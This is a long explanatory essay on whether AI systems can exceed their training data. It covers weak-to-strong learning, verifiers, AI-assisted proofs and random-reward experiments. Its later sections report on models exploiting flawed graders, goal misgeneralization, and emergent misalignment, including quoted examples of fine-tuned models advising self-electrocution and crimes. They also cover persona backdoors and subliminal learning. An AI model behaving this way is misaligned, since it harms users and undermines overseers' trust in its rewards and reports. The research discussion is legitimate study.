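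Timothy B. Lee's physics student gains little from her last 180 textbooks because they repeat what she already knows. If the books covered 200 different subjects, no person could master them all, and some of the connections between the subjects might be new. Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy does not cover discovering a skill that none of the experts had, which they leave to future work.

### Strong models with weak teachers

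Selection and voting both need many teachers, but a model can also outdo a single poor teacher if it already knows something about the subject. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released four years before GPT-4. On a range of language tasks, the student made fewer mistakes than its teacher. With an extra term in the training objective that let it keep its own answers when it was confident, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5, though still well short of what GPT-4 could do with correct labels.

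The student could do this because it had learned about language in pretraining, and the labels mainly indicated which task to perform. The result refutes the ceiling claim if "training data" means only the labels, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 exceeded everything in its pretraining data.

Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that the gains depended heavily on the teacher and student knowing different things. They also found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so students may have fewer chances to correct their teachers as models improve.

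### Predicting Tycho Brahe's records

In all these experiments, the text records what people or simulated experts believe. But people also write down things they did not decide and could not have predicted, such as measurements. Yudkowsky and Soares base a bolder argument on this in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to their book.

In the late 1500s the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later used the records to discover that planets move in ellipses, which inspired Isaac Newton's theory of gravity. Brahe never found these laws. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that was trained only on texts from before 1602, none of which mention Brahe, and has to predict each figure he wrote in his journal. It will score better if it can work out when Mars will appear to stop and move backwards across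 the sky. Training strengthens whatever parts of the network help with this, even though Brahe could not have done it.

Brahe's records depended on how planets move, and Kepler extracted the pattern from them, so the data processing inequality does not rule out a model that outperforms Brahe. The figures in his journal came mostly from observing the sky, and a model that predicts them perfectly has to be better at astronomy than he was. The theorem about perfect imitators does not apply here because it concerns an imitator of Brahe's opinions.

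Training may still not find such a model, and a model that predicts planets well may not understand them in a way that carries over to other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a model can in principle surpass its teacher. They thought the language models of early 2025 were "not quite there yet", and in a note they cite studies of models that learned from orbits but failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

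### Models that learned orbits but not gravity

The best-known of these studies comes close to testing the Brahe argument directly. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on millions of simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is exact, and in that respect it far surpassed Brahe.

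The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to:

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. If the network had already learned something equivalent to this law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)).

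A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network may have had little chance to learn that part of the law from positions. But three of the five formulas also left out the distance, which can be calculated from the positions. When the researchers trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb, each of which worked for one kind of task.

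In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the developers' choices. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started without information about which bins were next to each other, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch, and it did so badly. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the positions it saw in training, which taught it to recover from its own mistakes when predicting far ahead.

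With these changes the network learned Kepler's laws, or something very like them. When it saw up to 100 earlier positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. When they limited it to the last two positions, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which needs only the planet's position and velocity, but too few to fit an ellipse reliably.

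This shows that a general-purpose network can learn a representation of force from positions alone, though the network did not produce an equation. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they chose the limit of two positions because they knew how Newton's laws work.

The result poses another problem for the Brahe argument, because training that rewards accurate prediction would have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's law of gravity. The network that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one that saw two, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. But the simulated planets in both studies did not pull on one another, so their orbits were exact ellipses and a model could predict them accurately without learning a more general law. Training on records that also included comets deflected by Jupiter, the tides and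 falling apples might favour such a law, but neither study tested this.

### Models that have read only old texts

A more realistic test is to train a language model on texts from before some discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1900 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, so several groups have trained models from scratch on old text.

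One of the largest is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on English text published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They showed it a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write more. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved some of them, but every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. Its best answer was a program to decode a cipher, which it made by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the encoding program. The model had apparently learned that decoding is the reverse of encoding, even though its training text predates digital computers. It was still much worse at writing Python than a model of the same design trained on the modern web.

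Old text is another example of "garbage in, garbage out". Levine and colleagues found that text produced by ordinary scanning software was so full of misread letters that a model trained on it learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

Later knowledge also leaks into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure such leaks by testing a model on 2,344 historical events to see whether it has learned about any that happened after its cutoff. Until a model passes a test like this, nobody can be sure that an apparent discovery didn't come from later text in its training data.

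The discovery that people most want to test is general relativity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model that knew only what people knew in 1911 could arrive at the theory, as Einstein did in 1915. Early attempts have not come close. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily based on an article in Nature, describes one by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led to modern physics. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Mostly, however, the model imitated the language of old physics without following the reasoning.

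In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that we should expect such failures. He thinks language models have mastered finding patterns in data and are getting good at deducing consequences from premises, but lack a way to invent new premises. Einstein had very little data that called for general relativity, so he could not have found it by looking for patterns. Zahavy accepts that a modern model might have derived the theory's consequences if given Einstein's assumptions.

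The experiments so far cannot settle whether Zahavy is right. The models trained on old text are small by current standards, and much of their text is badly scanned, so their failures are weak evidence about what a larger model with cleaner text could do. A theoretical result supports him, but it depends on a questionable assumption. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) shows that discovery is practically impossible for any learning method under the conditions of an earlier theory of why language models make things up. That theory assumes, roughly, that no statement missing from the training data is much more likely to be true than any other. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, which nobody can deduce, but it describes science poorly, because known facts make some conjectures far more plausible than others. The paper replaces the assumption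 with a model in which discoveries lie on a narrow frontier of plausible conjectures. A system that explores this frontier will also produce falsehoods, so it needs some way to tell which of its conjectures are true.

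## Checking what a system learns from tested results

A system that can test whether its conjectures are true does not have to rely on what people believed when they wrote its training data. It needs a **verifier**, a test that separates right results from wrong ones, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game. The system proposes answers, the verifier checks them, training makes the successful ones more likely, and the cycle repeats.

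Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 1% of its attempts. If it imitated its own attempts, it would stay at 1%, and if it always gave its most common answer, it might never be right. But in 500 attempts at one problem, it has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of succeeding at least once, and a verifier can pick out the success. If each round of training then doubles the odds of success, they rise from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven rounds. After ten rounds, the model succeeds 91% of the time.

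Voting cannot do this, because it favours whatever most people or most attempts agree on. In the earlier chess example, three of the five players fell for a trap. Playing the games to the end would expose the mistake, because their move loses.

The loop needs some correct answers to start with. Doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero, so if a model never finds a right answer, the verifier has nothing to approve. Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems.

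The data processing inequality does not prevent a system from learning from tested results. If the verifier is a laboratory experiment, each result provides more data about the world. If the verifier is a set of rules, the answers already follow from the rules, but the system still gains by computing them, and Finzi and colleagues' theory takes that computation into account.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known demonstration came from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after learning from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It started with the rules and played at random at first.

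For each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure followed the suggestions several moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The program played both sides of each game this way, and the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the result of the game. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games for the next round of training.

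*New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (Axios, 2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero had found new moves and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A program that wins 100 games out of 100 probably wins at least 97% of the time, by the same rule an auditor would use for a sample of 100 labels with no errors.

AlphaGo Zero started by learning from random moves, which are about as bad as training data for Go can be. If a system's output could be no better than its data, AlphaGo Zero would have kept playing at random. Even the most cautious version of this claim, that a system cannot do better than the best people could, is false for Go, because AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against a program that had already beaten one of the best human players.

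People still designed the network and the search, and they chose winning as the aim, just as Samuel had for checkers. David Silver, who led the work, concluded that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume when they think machine learning is about data and computing power. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, which quotes him, reported hopes that the method would help in fields that a computer can simulate well, such as protein folding. Go is unusually well suited to the method because a computer can easily play millions of games and the rules always determine the winner correctly.

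### Language models with checkable answers

Developers now use a similar loop on language models, though these start out pretrained rather than behaving randomly. In the kind of training that Zhu and Kang studied, a model might write eight solutions to a maths problem and earn 1 point for each solution whose final answer matches the stored answer.

A common method then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training makes the two right solutions more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every adjusted score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. For programming tasks, developers use tests that run the code instead of a stored answer.

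People supply the question and the final answer, but the model writes the working, so it can learn a way of solving problems that isn't in any textbook. This version of the method still requires somebody to know the answer in advance. A proof checker removes that requirement because it tests every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### The unit distance conjecture

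An unsolved mathematical problem is a good test of the ceiling claim, since no training text can contain the solution. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does better, with roughly this many pairs for some constant *C*:

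*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

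OpenAI's staff gave the problem to the model, a general-purpose reasoning model not built for mathematics, as part of a collection of Erdős problems. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and two colleagues, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, verified the proof. Nine outside mathematicians also checked it and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used an AI assistant to improve the explanation.

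The model also relied on much earlier human work. Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system called the Gaussian integers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces this system with an endless sequence of more complicated ones. Mathematicians had known for decades that such sequences exist, and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, in Scientific American, quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

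Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, tried to measure how hard the proof was by asking how many hints an expert would need to find it. One hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another to try a sequence of ever larger number systems. He guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for a celebrated 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

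Even if the model only recombined what was in its data, as a defender of the ceiling claim could say, it found a combination that experts had missed for 80 years. Most human proofs also combine known tools. Abreu and colleagues' small models struggled even to join two facts from different people.

Most experts had also believed the conjecture, and Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, thinks they probably spent most of their effort trying to prove it. The literature contained a shared error, in the sense used for labels, and a system that only repeated the most common opinion would have repeated that error.

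### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together land in different places. The conjecture was that distant points must then land in different places too, so that another polynomial map can reverse the first.

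In July 2026 mathematicians working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a map for which this is false. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with fraction arithmetic.

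Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map on 20 July. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the answer. They checked the result the same day in Isabelle, a program that verifies formal proofs, and extended it to every dimension above three. The two-dimensional case remains open.

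Finding this map required good proposals as well as easy checking. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that 1,299 terms in the determinant have to cancel, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients. A program that tried polynomials at random would almost certainly never have produced it. What a model learned from human mathematics in pretraining can help it make better proposals.

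The counterexample was apparently missing from that training. A blogger asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the announcement, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that sets tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, and this time the human contribution was larger. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge says he directed the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting and found the corresponding situation for the primes. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude worked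 out how long a chain of a certain construction the proof needed, and the answer astonished him.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argued that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone. He also pointed to the importance of Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had built over several years. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do unaided than the unit distance result is. But nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have copied the proof.

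The proof came as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
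- Several separate proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 files passed a separate check, and that a version that Anthropic staff and Claude had shortened to about 76,000 lines passed another.

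Mathematicians could accept the proof before they understood it. One expert told Quanta Magazine, for *Transformation*, that Alpöge's informal outline made no sense and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for human readers. Within two days of the announcement it had reached 265 pages, but it still left thirteen steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language.

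A reliable verifier can also make a system useful when most of its attempts fail. A system that finds one valid proof in a hundred attempts can be very useful if the verifier discards the other 99, whereas a doctor who is right once in a hundred cases is useless. People who call a system's output garbage often have its average quality in mind, but that average is a poor guide to what the system can achieve with a verifier.

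### Random rewards that raised test scores

Neither these results nor higher test scores after reinforcement learning show how much of the models' ability came from tested attempts and how much from pretraining. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained language models on maths problems but gave rewards at random instead of for correct answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that training with random rewards raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. Rewarding right answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards did little for models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, and made some of them worse.

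A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so nearly three quarters of the improvement in Qwen's score did not depend on the verifier's verdicts. Zhu and Kang's experiment with random answers, by contrast, rewarded a model only when it matched a particular wrong number, and accuracy fell.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for Qwen's improvement, including that its pretraining data contained the test questions. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on a 2025 mathematics competition, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a test without this contamination.

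Another explanation is clipping, a feature of the training method that limits how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a phrase with a probability of 90% has no room to rise that far, so the limit restricts only its decreases. Over many updates with random rewards, text that was already likely can therefore become more likely. Qwen already tended to reason about maths in the style of computer code, and strengthening this habit may have raised its score.

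Later work disputes this too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its researchers believed Qwen had not seen, and found that clipping under random rewards mainly changed how varied a model's answers were. *Checking the Checkers* describes evidence that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family can improve. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so the question remains open.

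*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the maths problems with meaningless strings of text. Training on random rewards gave sharply different results depending on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the string. This suggests that the prompt can bring out behaviour a model already has, which some of the random updates then strengthen. The paper proposes using random rewards to measure how much of a skill further training can draw out of a model without any feedback on its answers.

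Anyone who claims that a verifier taught a model something new should therefore compare that model with a copy trained on random rewards, using test questions written after the model's pretraining. Memorization cannot explain the skill of AlphaGo Zero, which had no pretraining, or a solution to a previously unsolved problem. But a language model may already have much of its mathematical skill when pretraining ends. That would support the ceiling claim very little, because it would mean that a model can learn more from imitation than its ordinary answers show.

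### Where no cheap verifier exists

Marcus doubts that the success in mathematics will spread to fields such as medicine and business, where formal proof is hard to get. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Both men think progress depends on testing, but they differ over how many important tasks have a good test.

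How long a test takes matters as well as how accurate it is. If a system needs 10,000 test results and each takes a second, it finishes in under three hours. If each takes a month and only one test can run at a time, it needs more than 800 years. Edison could reliably test a filament by checking whether the bulb kept glowing, but someone had to build each bulb. The point about slow tests is the strongest part of Timothy B. Lee's argument, though running many tests in parallel, or simulating them, can shorten the wait.

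Some questions cannot be tested this way, at least for years. AI safety research often involves predicting the risks of systems that do not exist yet, or deciding whether a model has something like an intention to deceive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which safety research is worth doing. An AI model wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored each from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

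The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used revised scores and kept only those in which the researchers had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 right. This may be because models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question.

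Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

The labels in this test are the researchers' preferences, so if a model judged proposals better than the researchers did, the test would count its disagreements as mistakes. A developer who used the labels as rewards would train a model to predict what researchers like. The researchers' random errors would tend to cancel, but the model would learn any prejudice most of them shared. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had been given enough time to form a considered opinion. Better labels would raise the limit on what a model could learn from them, but they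 would still depend on human judgement.

### Flawed verifiers

A verifier that makes mistakes is itself a bad input. Suppose it accepts a right answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. A model that is right a fraction *p* of the time earns this average reward:

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

As long as *t* is greater than *f*, a more accurate model gets a higher average reward. If *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, raising accuracy from 20% to 60% raises the average reward from 0.24 to 0.52. Training can still work, though more slowly, much as Angluin and Laird's customs official could learn from unreliable searches. If *t* equals *f*, accuracy does not affect the average reward, as in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

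This calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. Suppose instead that the checker always accepts answers containing a certain phrase. A model that always uses the phrase gets a reward of 1 every time, while a model that is always right but never uses it averages 0.8. Once a model produces the phrase by chance, training will make the phrase more common, and further training will make the problem worse. Kearns and Li imagined an adversary who chose the most damaging errors, but here ordinary trial and error can find them.

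Whether a model finds such a flaw depends partly on what it can already do. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce the triggering answer cannot exploit the flaw. In one experiment, a Llama model resisted exploiting a flawed reward even after researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size exploited it. A checker that was safe with one model may therefore fail with another.

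Even a perfect proof checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written. If someone had stated the Riemann hypothesis incorrectly in Lean, the checker could have accepted a valid proof of a different statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore examined the statement separately from the proof, relying on people who knew what the hypothesis was supposed to mean.

Outside mathematics, developers often use another AI model as the grader, which introduces the shared errors that Kohli and others measured. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. It seemed to him very good at "going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one commentator's impression and does not establish how OpenAI trained the model, but training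 against a flawed grader could produce that combination. Habits learned this way can also spread to tasks that nobody grades.

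## Checking whether good data produces good behaviour

If a flawed grader teaches a model bad habits, the bad behaviour still came from bad input, so the case fits the reflection claim that good input is enough for good behaviour. A harder test of the claim is whether a system can learn something its developers did not want even when every reward and example is correct. AI researchers use the term **misalignment** when a system pursues aims, or shows behaviour, that its developers did not intend.

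### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play it. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising one route, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

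The agent learned to play well. The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. They call this **goal misgeneralisation**, which means that a system in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. They think it may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, which can only cause accidents, because a capable agent can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

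Every reward in training was correct, but an agent that went for the coin would have earned the same points on every level as one that just went right, so training on those rewards could not select for one over the other. This is underspecification of goals instead of answers, though here the agents behaved the same way whatever their random seed.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. That small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it.

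A defender of the reflection claim can correctly reply that the training levels were too much alike. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. In a set of 100,000 levels, that would be 2,000 in which reaching the coin was different from reaching the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was also enough.

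But developers can only fix the data this way if they think of the wrong goal in advance. In CoinRun, that is easy once somebody has pointed out the wrong goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so nobody could call either choice a mistake without knowing what the developers intended.

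A third game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, including keys it had no use for, because it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

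### Narrow training with broad effects

A language model can go wrong in many more ways than an agent in a video game, because its pretraining text describes so many kinds of behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example in 2025, by accident according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

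Researchers call this **emergent misalignment**. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that it did not appear in control models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational. The security flaws were therefore not enough to cause the broader misbehaviour, and the apparent reason for writing them also mattered.

Insecure code is bad data, so a bad result fits "garbage in, garbage out". But a developer relying on that maxim would expect the model to write insecure code, not to advise people to commit crimes, since none of the 6,000 examples contained such advice.

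In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested the resulting models on 44 unrelated prompts. Wrong advice caused broad misalignment in every subject, while correct advice caused none. When asked how to make money fast, a model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, although a person checking the data would be more likely to miss it.

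Wang and colleagues think the fine-tuning strengthened a character the model had already learned in pretraining. To see how this could happen in a simplified case, suppose a model treats its answers as coming from a helpful character with 99% probability and from a malicious one with 1%. The helpful character gives dangerous car advice 5% of the time and the malicious one gives it 50% of the time. Each example of dangerous advice then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 10. After three examples, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91%. The malicious character also gives bad advice on other subjects, so the model's answers about money get worse too. The odds would hardly change if the examples showed a teacher asking for insecure code, because a helpful character would also supply it.

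There is evidence for something like the characters, although training does not literally calculate these odds. Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a network's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. One corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

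Reinforcement learning could produce the same effect. The researchers rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, and it became more misaligned as training went on, sometimes mentioning a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model already had some representation of general misbehaviour, which even a crude signal could strengthen.

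The damage was also easy to undo in their experiments. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment they could measure. When they trained on natural data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with.

### How large and reliable the effect is

Most studies of emergent misalignment have used a handful of questions and another AI model as the judge. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows some behaviour at a rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its score is:

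Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5, because the model has moved half the distance to the worst possible result.

The average score ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, with no clear relationship to size. When Domingues and colleagues kept the same prompts but trained on good answers, the scores were close to zero, so the bad answers had caused the higher scores. Qwen3.8-27B may have been the least affected because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected, also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been incompetence. The researchers trained each combination only once, so their figures don't show how much the results vary with the random seed.

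After training on insecure code, these models scored an average of zero on the eight questions that researchers usually ask, but the score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Anyone relying on the usual questions would have concluded that the training was harmless.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable these changes are. Its experiments also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. That quick recovery depended largely on the good and bad answers having different lengths. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The size of the effect can therefore depend on features of the data unrelated to right and wrong, which is a reason to doubt any single figure. This is also a problem for the reflection claim, since no developer intends answer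 length to affect a model's ethics.

### Harmless examples with harmful effects

In all these experiments, someone who read the data could at least have seen that something was wrong with it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Nobody would call these examples dangerous, but the models became somewhat misaligned on unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

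Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained a model on a similar dataset. Of its 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.88%) counted as misaligned. A dataset of answers about excrement produced 4.52% misaligned answers. Both proportions are small, but an earlier study found a comparable 4.01% after training on misaligned code. These results count against the idea that a model has to learn malice from malicious examples, though a model might still associate odd tastes with unpleasant people.

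In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 answers about personal details such as favourite music, all of which matched the life of Adolf Hitler. The model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. An auditor who checked the answers one at a time would have approved all 90, because none was harmful or identified Hitler by itself.

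Some data looks innocent however anyone reads it. In **subliminal learning**, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model picks up another's traits from data that has no apparent connection with them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. The researchers take a model and give it an instruction such as "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
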